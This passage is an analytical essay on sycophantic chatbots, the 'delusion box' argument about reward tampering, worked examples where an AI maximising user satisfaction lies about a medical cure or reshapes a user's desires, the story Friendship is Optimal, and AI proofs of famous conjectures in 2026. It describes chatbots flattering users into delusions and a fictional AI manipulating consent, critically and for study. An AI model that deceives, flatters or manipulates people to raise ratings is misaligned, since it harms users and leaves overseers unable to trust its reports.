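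Nine percent is not a large difference, but training on ratings favours whatever consistently raises them, even slightly. But the experiments are about quarrels rather than discoveries, and people may want honesty more when they plan to patent something than when they want to hear that they were right in a family argument.

People who like sycophantic replies don't necessarily want flattery. In one experiment, participants who thought the adviser more objective were more strongly swayed by its sycophantic replies. That suggests they valued the replies as honest judgments, as Nozick's deceived artist valued the praise. When users recognised the flattery in the April update, many complained. Others seem to want the warmth knowingly. Milton recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 that summer, members of a forum for people in relationships with chatbots held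 virtual funerals for their partners. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user wanted the warmth or took the flattery for an honest judgment.

### Measurements from 2026

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. In that sample, the model's labels matched the human majority 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions. Nine of the 19 people had developed new pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel.

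Conversations also tended to continue longer after chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. This is only a correlation, and excited users may both prompt such messages and keep typing. But a company that measured success by time spent chatting would count conversations about false breakthroughs as successes.

About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, and GPT-5 was still sycophantic in these logs. The 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, so we can't use their chats to judge what ordinary users experience. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't measure how many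 believe they have made a discovery.

A trial can separate cause from effect better than logs can. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes one in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their face-to-face social life and more likely to return to the chatbot. Return visits, like ratings, are a proxy, and in this trial they rose while part of the wellbeing they might indicate got worse.

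### Was ChatGPT trying to satisfy him?

By the second half of his conversation with ChatGPT, Brooks was crying, sleeping badly and afraid of being followed. An AI that wanted him to feel as satisfied as possible over the month would have left out the talk of surveillance and probably let him go to bed. The transcript fits better with a system that tends to produce whatever reply a user will like at that moment, without planning for how they will feel next week.

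User approval is also only one of the things that shape these systems. OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage sycophancy, and after the April update the company promised to test for it before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users seem happy. It says that later work with more than 170 mental health experts cut its model's improper responses to users in distress by 65 to 80 percent. Gemini gave Brooks both a flattering answer and the sober one that ended his belief in a breakthrough, depending on how he put the question. A system that optimised only for user satisfaction would probably not have given the sober answer.

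*AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that ChatGPT can describe why it is wrong to encourage a delusion and still go on encouraging one. On this view, its knowledge of right and wrong isn't connected in any simple way to what it does. OpenAI's explanation is that safety features can degrade in long chats. Either way, a chatbot that can explain what a user would want on reflection may not act on it.

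### The delusion box

Researchers had already described a purer form of the problem seen in these chatbots. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an idealised agent with a "delusion box", the ability to alter its own inputs however it likes. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a reward that arrives as part of its input. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* explains that such an agent would replace its input with whatever signals the maximum reward, regardless of what happened in the outside world. GreaterWrong's version of the article notes that Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument, that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

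The delusion box resembles an experience machine that the agent builds for itself. An AI that learns from human approval can also control its own reward if it can control what the person giving approval believes. In that case, the person is deluded rather than the AI.

We can state the difference between the two kinds of objective exactly. Suppose an action *a* leads to a state of the world *s* with probability P(s | a), and that someone then gives a report *o* about it with probability P(o | s, a). An objective over reports assigns each report a score r(o). An objective over the world assigns each state a value v(s). The expected scores of an action are:

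Reports: R(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(o | s, a) × r(o), summed over all states and reports

World: W(a) = Σ P(s | a) × v(s), summed over all states

Unlike W, R includes the probability of a report given the state of the world. An AI can therefore raise R by improving the world, which also raises W, or by changing only what people report, which leaves W unchanged. Felt satisfaction is like a report here, because it too depends on what the person believes.

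One proposal is to give an AI an objective of the second kind by having it calculate value from its own model of the world rather than from its raw inputs. Such an AI could foresee that entering the delusion box would not improve the world, so it would have no reason to enter. Its model might be wrong, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle where v comes from. If developers train v on people's ratings, the AI may learn to value the states in which people give high ratings, which would bring back the original problem.

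### A worked example

Suppose an AI is helping the medical researcher. It can do honest research, which yields a cure with probability 0.2. Her satisfaction will be 9 if the research succeeds and 3 if it fails. Or the AI can skip the research and try to persuade her that a cure exists, which works with probability 0.9. Her satisfaction will then be 9 if she believes it and 2 if she sees through it.

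- Honest research: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2
- Persuasion: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3

An AI that maximises her satisfaction will persuade her. It would switch to honest research only if research succeeded more than 88% of the time. An AI that maximises the chance of a cure will do the research, because research has a 20% chance of producing one and persuasion has none.

A third plan is to do the research and lie only if it fails. Its expected satisfaction is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 8.3 = 8.44, slightly more than the 8.3 from persuasion alone. The AI that maximises satisfaction would therefore value a one-in-five chance of curing the disease at 0.14 points, and it would drop the research if the work itself reduced satisfaction by more than that.

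Rewarding the AI for both satisfaction and real cures doesn't prevent this plan. Researching and then lying produces cures exactly as often as honest research does and scores higher on satisfaction, so it earns more reward however large the bonus for a cure. An AI rewarded only for cures is indifferent between the two. If the researcher also cares about knowing whether her patients are still ill, the objective has to include that.

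Suppose a check against the world, such as trial data she can inspect herself, has some probability of exposing a successful lie, and her satisfaction then falls from 9 to 2.

| Plan | Chance of a cure | Satisfaction, no checks | Half of lies exposed | All lies exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest research | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion only | 0 | 8.3 | 5.15 | 2.0 |
| Research, then lie if it fails | 0.2 | 8.44 | 5.92 | 3.4 |

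Honest research beats pure persuasion once checks expose about 65% of lies, but it beats the third plan only once they expose about 84%. Checks that catch most lies can therefore be enough to get the research done but not enough to get a failure reported honestly.

Most of Brooks's checks would have scored badly on this measure. He asked the chatbot that was misleading him, friends who were excited for him, and another chatbot that he had already told the conclusion. Implausibility is also a weaker reason to dismiss a chatbot's theorem now that AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures.

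A check must also happen early enough to affect the score. A user who approves of a reply on the third day and learns the truth on the nineteenth has already given that approval. The table treats the chance of exposure as fixed, but an AI that gained from lying could try to lower it. It could make the forged data harder to inspect, or give the researcher reasons to distrust a sceptical colleague, as ChatGPT gave Brooks reasons to discount his brother.

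## Friendship is Optimal, a story about an AI told to satisfy human values

In *Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 My Little Pony fan-fiction story by a writer called Iceman, an AI plans the rest of everyone's life, whereas ChatGPT seems to have had no plan for Brooks beyond its next reply. The toy company Hasbro hires a studio to make an online game based on its cartoon. The studio's head, Hanna, is an expert on AI. She gives the game's ruler, an AI called Princess Celestia, a single drive to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Readers call this AI CelestAI. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about fiction, Hanna wanted an AI that satisfied customers and wasn't malicious, and she hurried because she feared that somebody else would build a dangerous one first.

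Players first visit the game's world, Equestria, on a screen. CelestAI then invents a way to move a person's mind into the game permanently, which destroys the body. Nearly everyone eventually "emigrates," as the story calls it, humanity dies out on Earth, and CelestAI turns the planet and then other galaxies into hardware for running Equestria.

### How CelestAI gets consent

Hanna's rules forbid CelestAI to upload people or alter their minds unless they agree in speech or writing. The rules don't require people to be sober or to understand what they are agreeing to. CelestAI gives Lars, a colleague of Hanna's who cares mostly about money and status, a virtual beer at one of its centres. He gets drunk on that one beer, and the story hints that CelestAI put alcohol directly into his blood.

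She persuades David, a lonely student, through conversation alone. She tells him that people have lied to him all his life about what women want, and he decides to emigrate. Emigration also helps her persuade those who remain, because life on Earth gets worse and money buys less as workers leave for Equestria. When Lars complains that arranging events this way is coercion, she answers that it isn't under the definition Hanna programmed.

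CelestAI rarely lies outright, because people who caught her would stop trusting her. Instead, she misleads them by leaving things out or by saying things that are only literally true. One would expect this of an AI that gained from deception but was likely to be caught.

### A world for each person

Each emigrant lives in a "shard", a world that CelestAI designs around that person and fills with ponies she has made. Lars becomes Hoppy Times and spends most of his time on drink and sex. David becomes Light Sparks and studies magic.

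CelestAI gives him control of his new body at once, so he can walk as if he had been a pony for years. But he has to learn how to use his horn for magic because, according to TV Tropes, he wanted to start from scratch. When he has an insight, she awards him "bits", a kind of score. After comparing awards, he wonders whether the insight really made him four times happier than a good round of sex.

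CelestAI gives Light Sparks puzzles that are hard for him, and he understands what he is doing, so his progress is probably an achievement by Bradford's definition. It is less clear whether he could have failed, because CelestAI knows his mind completely and can presumably predict that he will solve the puzzles she sets. If she only predicts it, his success still depends on his ability, as when a teacher picks a problem that a good student will solve. But if she would also give him a hint whenever he got stuck, he is in the same position as the researcher with the steered cure.

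She can also adjust danger to suit each player. Dying in Equestria means some pain and a trip to the hospital. In the comments on a spin-off story by Chatoyance, readers discussed a pause button that makes a player's character untouchable. One guessed that their own copy of the game wouldn't have the button, because they valued the sense of what might happen.

David's kindness is a more troubling case than his magic. Before he emigrates, he defends a pony called Butterscotch from a bully, and the game raises his kindness score by two. CelestAI controls all the game's characters, including the bully, so David has rescued nobody. After he emigrates, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a mind of her own and removes the constant bullying from the pony's past.

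We can't tell from any of this which objective CelestAI has. TV Tropes describes her as seeking the theoretical maximum of each person's satisfaction, which sounds like felt satisfaction. But she would let Light Sparks learn magic the slow way whether she were maximizing his felt satisfaction or satisfying his informed preference. To tell the two apart, we would need someone who cares about something outside Equestria and would never find out whether it had happened.

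### What she would do about a disease or Mars

Suppose CelestAI meets the medical researcher and an engineer who wants people to walk on Mars and hopes to be one of them. The story has no main character like either of them, so any account of how CelestAI would treat them is partly guesswork.

CelestAI could do the work for them. The story shows something like this with disease, since many of the first emigrants are terminally ill and uploaded people have perfect health. The researcher's patients would stop suffering, although nobody would have discovered a treatment. The researcher might also doubt that the patients had survived. If an upload is a copy of a person and not the same person, CelestAI has killed the patients and made healthy replacements.

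For Mars, though, the story suggests the engineer might not reach the real planet. CelestAI sends probes to distant stars, so she could surely get a crew there. But she consumes the solar system, including Mars, for matter to use in computing, so the engineer could end up walking on a simulated Mars instead.

CelestAI could instead offer a simulation openly, as she mostly does in the story. People who emigrate know that Equestria is a game, even if she hasn't told them everything. Presumably she would offer the engineer a simulated Mars with ponies on it. A simulated epidemic for the researcher would raise a further problem because it needs patients. If they have minds, CelestAI has made people ill so that someone can enjoy curing them. If they don't, the researcher is dealing with puppets, as David was when he defended Butterscotch.

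Or she could persuade them to want something else. She persuades David and Lars to abandon their lives on Earth, but neither had a project like a cure to give up, so the story doesn't show how she would argue with someone who did. She could also change the desire directly, with permission, as she does with Lars, who doesn't enjoy being a pony until she alters his brain. She would presumably offer to delete a wish to reach Mars, though this is again an inference.

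The phrase "through friendship and ponies" makes this harder to interpret, because a real expedition with a human crew might not count toward CelestAI's goal at all, however much the engineer wanted it. But deleting those words wouldn't guarantee an expedition. The expedition would still use resources that could satisfy many other people, and changing the engineer's mind might take fewer.

### What can be real in a simulation

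The engineer might be wrong to dismiss the simulated Mars. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual reality is genuine reality. On his view, a virtual tree is a real digital object, a structure of data inside a computer, though not a genuine tree. It affects other things and continues to exist when nobody is thinking about it. It needn't involve an illusion, because an experienced user knows that it is virtual.

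Some virtual things are also genuine examples of their kind. A virtual calculator, for example, really calculates. Chalmers also points out that people in a virtual world can make their own choices, unlike people in Nozick's experience machine. He answers Nozick's complaint that the machine's reality is made by people by noting that cities are too.

This lets us sort what people might achieve in Equestria:

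- A proof is as valid there as anywhere else, because its validity doesn't depend on where the mathematician is.
- A skill is real if the person can do the thing reliably, although skill at horn magic is useless outside Equestria.
- A friendship can be real if both friends have minds. Butterscotch qualifies only after CelestAI gives her one, and even then CelestAI designed her to suit David.
- A treatment discovered in a simulation can be a real discovery if the simulated biology is accurate enough. Real patients get better only if somebody then treats them.
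- A landing on Mars can't happen there, because Mars is a particular planet and the simulation is somewhere else.

Other philosophers think Chalmers grants virtual things too much reality. Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman's *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?* (2019) treats virtual objects as fictional. On this view, the images on the screen are props in a game of make-believe, like the mud that children pretend is a pie, and the engineer's virtual landing happened only in a story she helped to tell. Philip Brey takes a middle position. He thinks institutions such as money can be real in a virtual world, because they exist wherever people collectively accept them, but that virtual physical objects are only simulations.

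These philosophers disagree about what a virtual landing is, but none of them needs to call it a landing on Mars. Their dispute matters more when the wish is less specific. If the engineer mainly wanted to cross a hostile desert with a crew she trusted, Chalmers can say she did something much like that, while McDonnell and Wildman would say the desert was make-believe. Even they can accept that her planning and her loyalty to the crew were real, just as a chess player uses real skill to protect a pretend king.

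Chalmers thinks that the words of someone who has always lived in a simulation refer to the digital things around them. So if Equestria had a red planet called Mars, a pony born in Equestria who wanted to reach Mars could get exactly what she wanted by going there. The same trip wouldn't give the engineer what she wanted, at least at first, because she learned the word "Mars" from the planet in our sky.

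### Wants that are easier to satisfy

The pony's want is easier for CelestAI to satisfy than the engineer's, so CelestAI has a reason to turn the engineer's want into the pony's. Philosophers and economists worried about a similar process in people long before they considered AI. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but only because he couldn't get them. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. He asked why a society should judge its policies by how well they satisfy people's wants if people have come to want only what they can get.

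The economist Amartya Sen made the same complaint about measuring poverty by how content people are. People who are poor for life may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wishing for more. Sen's evidence includes a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were a notably deprived group, yet only 2.5% of them described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers. Sen concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be. By that standard, the engineer has lost something if Mars is no longer there to visit, even if she has stopped minding.

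An AI could deliberately cause the kind of change in desires that the fox underwent without anyone intending it. Let s(w, d) be how well a world w fits a person's desires d, and let d₀ be her current desires. If the AI can choose only the world, the best it can achieve is the maximum of s(w, d₀) over w. If it can also choose her desires, the best it can achieve is the maximum of s(w, d) over both w and d, which is never lower and will usually be higher. An AI scored on how well the world fits whatever people end up wanting therefore has a standing reason to change what they want.

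Suppose a real expedition has a 60% chance of reaching Mars, and the engineer's values would be satisfied to a score of 10 if it gets there and 2 if it doesn't. The expected score is 6.8. A simulated Mars would score 4 by what she wants now, since she would like the scenery. If the AI first changed her so that a simulated Mars was all she wanted, the simulation would score 10.

| Plan | Scored by what she wants now | Scored by what she wants afterwards |
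|---|---|---|
| Real expedition | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Open simulation, wants unchanged | 4 | 4 |
| Change her wants, then simulate | 4 | 10 |

Scoring everything by her present wants would remove the incentive, but then the AI would go on building the rocket even if she lost interest in Mars because she had children or took up the cello. The AI could count only changes that it didn't cause, but an AI that she talks to every day influences most of what she thinks about.

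In *constitutional ai alignment*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter is less sure that changing preferences is always a failure. Many human preferences suit the environments we come from, so it is hard to change them without leaving people less well adapted. If an AI managed it, the commenter thinks the result would be much like genetic engineering, and whether it was bad would depend on the details. That is a fair point about changes such as reducing a taste for revenge. But adaptation is a weak test when the AI also builds the environment, as it does for Lars, who is perfectly adapted to a shard full of beer.

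### Does consent remove the objection?

Elster didn't object to every change of desire. He contrasted the fox, whose wants changed without his noticing, with people who deliberately shape their own desires, as the Stoics tried to do. A smoker who takes a drug to stop craving cigarettes, unlike the fox, has chosen the change. If the engineer asked CelestAI to remove a longing that was making her miserable, forbidding the change would seem arrogant.

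Lars seems at first to choose the change himself. He finds his first month as a pony unpleasant and asks CelestAI to make him enjoy it. He would have refused if she had proposed this on the first day. He then asks why she didn't lead him to want the change himself, and she stares at him until he realises that she did.

A consent rule doesn't remove the incentive to change people's wants. Suppose the AI may change the engineer only if she says yes, and will otherwise mount the expedition. If she says yes with probability *p*, the expected score, judged by her later wants, is 10*p* + 6.8(1 − *p*). This is more than 6.8 whenever *p* is above zero, so the AI will ask if there is any chance she'll agree. With *p* at 0.9, it expects 9.68. It also gains from raising *p*, whether by giving her good arguments or by giving her an unpleasant month.

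A person's agreement to a change also becomes weaker evidence that it is good for them as the persuader improves. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation, and 90% of patients who would benefit agree to it, compared with 20% of those who wouldn't. Patients who would benefit are then four and a half times as likely to agree. If CelestAI could persuade 99% of the people who would benefit from a change and 98% of those who wouldn't, their agreement would be almost no evidence that the change was good for them. In the story she is about that persuasive. According to another TV Tropes page, she could arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to emigrate, and she fails only with the last man on Earth, who dies without agreeing.

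One can answer that consent gives permission as well as evidence, and that adults are entitled to make bad decisions. Every decision has causes, and people talk each other into things all the time. But we already treat some agreements as giving no permission, such as those obtained by getting someone drunk. Unlike alcohol, CelestAI's control over Lars's month left his reasoning intact. It seems closer to a landlord turning off the heating and then offering a tenant money to leave. The tenant may reason perfectly well and still have a complaint about how the landlord made the offer attractive.

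Asking people afterwards doesn't help either. A changed Lars will approve of the change, since she changed him so that he would.

Consent could mean more if the AI had no stake in the answer, or if the person could try the new desire for a week and go back. If the engineer gave up Mars under either condition, she would have no complaint. But nobody would have walked on Mars, and anyone else who cared about that would still not have what they wanted.

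### Utopia or horror

The blogger Gwern's essay *MLP* describes readers as split remarkably evenly between those who find the story's world a utopia and those who find it a particularly horrifying dystopia. It quotes a typical reaction, which calls that world hell but better than ours. Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, and TV Tropes notes that some readers needed someone to tell them it was cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment.

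The two sides often compare the story's outcome with different things. In *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter saw it as a utopia because it preserved a lot of value and people seemed satisfied. They would choose it over the present world, but didn't think it the best possible one. In *Friendship is Optimal*, a thread on a forum about the fictional Eldraeverse, a reviewer thinks humanity got absurdly lucky compared with what usually happens to people who build such AIs, but would still want much tighter rules on consent.

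Readers also differ over whose interests count. CelestAI protects only beings who fit the definition of "human" that Hanna gave her. One alien species with six limbs happens to fit, so she persuades its members to upload. She kills other intelligent species for their matter. She also makes ponies whose purpose is to please the person at the centre of the shard, and she designs them to be happy with this.

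A reader could be horrified by the dead aliens but not object to Light Sparks's magic lessons. The split among readers is therefore weak evidence of how many people would miss real achievement in Equestria.

### Iceman's view in 2023

In 2023, eleven years after publishing the story, Iceman wrote a post called *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*. In it he rejected the story's view of AI, which came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worked on the theory of such systems. In that view, an AI has a formal utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and improves itself to score higher. "Nothing we have actually looks like this story!" he wrote. He argued that neither GPT nor AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has such a utility function, and that even AutoGPT, an early attempt to make a language model act on its own, wasn't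 an agent in MIRI's sense.

Part of this is out of date, because language models now routinely work as agents on long tasks and do some of the research that goes into their successors. But Iceman's main point still holds, since nobody builds language models by writing down one goal like CelestAI's and having the system maximise it.

His point weakens the story as a forecast more than it weakens the argument about changing wants. That argument applies to any system that is rewarded in training when people end up satisfied and that can influence what would satisfy them. A chatbot trained on ratings fits this description to some degree, even if it never plans a month ahead.

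The difference matters more for Hanna's safeguards. CelestAI can exploit the word "consent" because Hanna gave her a narrow definition. A language model learns the word from how people use it, and would probably not count a drunk man's yes as consent. Lars's request to enjoy being a pony is harder to recognise as invalid, because it would look like ordinary consent to anyone who didn't know how CelestAI had planned the month before it.

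## Famous mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

CelestAI satisfies people partly by changing what they want. Mathematicians, by contrast, had wanted solutions to their open problems for decades before AI began to supply them in 2026. They had named these problems in prize lists, papers and grant proposals, so it was clear what they wanted. AI solved hundreds of the problems in about three months, and many of the mathematicians who had asked for solutions said that AI was harming something they cared about more.

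### From the Clay list to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* quotes the mathematician Alain Connes, who said at the time that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". Over the next 25 years people solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

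By the spring of 2026, language models were starting to solve research problems. In June, a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a set of 23 recommendations that grew out of a workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, discusses several of them in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Under those he discusses, mathematicians who use AI in their own work should disclose the tools they use, track down the human sources of ideas that a program failed to credit, and reserve credit and responsibility for people.

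On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes Millennium problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and the problem asks whether they allow a smooth flow to break down and reach unlimited speed. OpenAI's proof shows that they do. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. OpenAI had started on its own initiative a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had resolved a related problem.

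Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). More than 8,000 researchers have since endorsed it.

OpenAI released another 722 papers on 6 October, covering 372 open problems. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) collects reactions from mathematicians. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who had signed the declaration, found that the model had solved every major open problem he had mentioned in public, and he cried so hard that he woke his daughter.

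On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge and Buckmaster also published a stronger Navier-Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

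### Problems as a proxy for understanding

The 25 medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems was only ever "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Their declaration compares famous problems to landmarks, against which mathematicians could measure how well they understood the surrounding subject. A solution was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify the proof, often for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also set problems for students mainly to develop their skills. The medallists fear that mass-producing solutions could undermine the understanding that problems were meant to promote.

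The proxy worked because people both solved the problems and checked the proofs. Someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new way of thinking about it, and others would not accept the proof until somebody had followed the reasoning. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that, for most of history, convincing people that a theorem is true and explaining why it is true were therefore the same act. Lean can verify a proof without anyone following the reasoning, so Alpöge could be confident in his proof while conceding in a footnote that his own summary of Claude's parts of it "might make zero sense".

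Because solving a problem and understanding its solution used to go together, it was also hard to tell how much mathematicians valued each. Suppose they value having a problem solved at *a* and understanding the solution at *b*. If every proof brings both, they will compete for proofs as if each were worth *a* + *b*. An observer can estimate the sum, but not *a* or *b* separately. A proof without understanding is worth only *a*, which could be nearly the whole sum or nearly nothing. An AI that had learned mathematicians' values from their prizes and grant proposals would have had the same problem, however much of the record it had read.

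Tao had made a more general version of the argument in August, before the Navier-Stokes proof. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to develop theories, train successors, sustain a community and make things of lasting beauty. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could pursue one or two and leave the rest unstated. He invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this, because generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory and AI companies profit from achievements they can advertise.

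Tao then tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving. He starts with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible, and adds a condition whenever he sees a way to meet the goal without giving mathematicians what they want. The solutions must be correct. Mathematicians must be able to read and understand them, and then absorb them into their own work. Finally, the results must become part of the field's definitive theory, in the form that textbooks teach. AI speeds up finding and checking proofs much more than the later stages, so he expects proofs to pile up faster than anybody can digest them.

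He seems to think this has happened. Soon after the Riemann proof, he said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared the method to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. That was an early judgment of an enormous proof. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that its ideas were completely different from those in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, which had combined many familiar ideas.

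The declaration does overstate how good the proxy used to be. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from roots can solve equations of degree five or higher, and Évariste Galois later showed why by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman writes that mathematicians have nearly forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. So a human proof could also settle a famous question without giving people most of the understanding they wanted.

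### Gowers, Nguyen and Doğan

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) he rejects the claim that solving problems is only a proxy. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and see understanding as a very important means to that end, to those who mainly want understanding and see problem solving as the means. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he worries that the declaration implies that a large fraction of mathematicians, including him, have the wrong temperament.

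Even if Gowers is right about problem-solvers, they may not all be pleased with 2026, because "wanting to solve problems" can mean two things. A person may want the Riemann hypothesis settled, or may want to be the one who settles it. Claude's proof satisfies the first want and rules out the second, so a mathematician who wanted to be the solver gets nothing from it, though one who wanted understanding can at least study it.

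Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections will age badly. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has kept changing, from geometric construction to symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He sees AI proofs as the next step. Interpreting them may take many mathematicians, which could be useful because it would force people to decide what is worth understanding.

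Nguyen also argues that mathematicians have always relied on some theorems they don't fully understand, so a machine-checked proof gives them more to build on. This seems right about the Riemann hypothesis. Many published results assumed it was true. They now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why, so *a*, in the terms used above, is not zero.

Last, he compares mathematics with navigation. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem with large rewards attached. GPS now does it without any expertise from the user, and nobody mourns the change. If the famous problems turn out to be easy for machines with enough computing power, he would count that as a discovery too. But sailors wanted to know their longitude to get where they were going, and GPS fully meets that need, so the comparison fits mathematics only to the extent that people wanted theorems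 in order to use them. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* makes a similar distinction. It predicts that few people will care how AI came to cure cancer, but notes that some abstract mathematics has little practical application and exists mainly for human understanding.

Proofs and Prompts published a second response by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding but finds the declaration naive, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are corporations and there was never a reason to expect their commercial aims to match mathematicians' own. He adds that mathematicians built the institutions that hire people by their publication lists, and he thinks it strange for them to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In the spring, the mathematician David Bessis had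 complained in *The fall of the theorem economy* about his field's obsession with who proved a theorem first.

A young researcher who needs a job will publish theorems whatever she values, because the hiring committee counts them. Her behaviour therefore reflects the committee's proxy, and it doesn't show that mathematicians cared about theorems all along and came to value understanding only when they began to lose to AI. At least some mathematicians valued understanding long before AI gave them a motive to. In August, Tao had quoted the same creed from a 1994 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet a quota of theorems and succeed only if they help people think more clearly.

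Doğan's point about corporations also limits what we can learn about AI from 2026. OpenAI's staff, not its model, chose the problems, and they were not trying to work out what mathematicians would want on reflection. The result is better evidence of what happens when somebody acts only on stated preferences than of what an AI that satisfies human values would do.

### What a perfect explanation would restore

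Many of the complaints are about proofs that people can't follow. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on the Navier-Stokes problem, told Mint that OpenAI's 166-page paper was "a bit of a Frankenstein" of existing research. But Tao expects AI to get considerably better at exposition, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, predicts that within a few years AI will also propose conjectures and insightful definitions. If an AI could explain each of its proofs perfectly to any reader and credit every source, mathematicians would regain some of what they say they have lost.

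Tao worries that even good explanations can be too smooth. When a human author struggled with a step, the paper usually shows it through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao learned to think like the mathematician Jean Bourgain by fighting through papers that had once frustrated him. But a perfect explainer would know where readers need to struggle in order to learn, and would leave the difficulty in.

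Some understanding seems to come only from trying the problem oneself. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven, beginning with the case of cubes. As he reconstructs it, he wrote out the differences between successive cubes, hoping to see why none was itself a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have differences 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to the constant *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He didn't prove the theorem, but when he later studied difference sequences at school, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

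No explanation of Fermat's Last Theorem would have given Gowers this kind of understanding, but a good teacher could have, by giving him the case of cubes to try and saying nothing more. Leonhard Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know this and learned just as much from trying it. So this kind of understanding requires attempting a problem, but not necessarily an open one.

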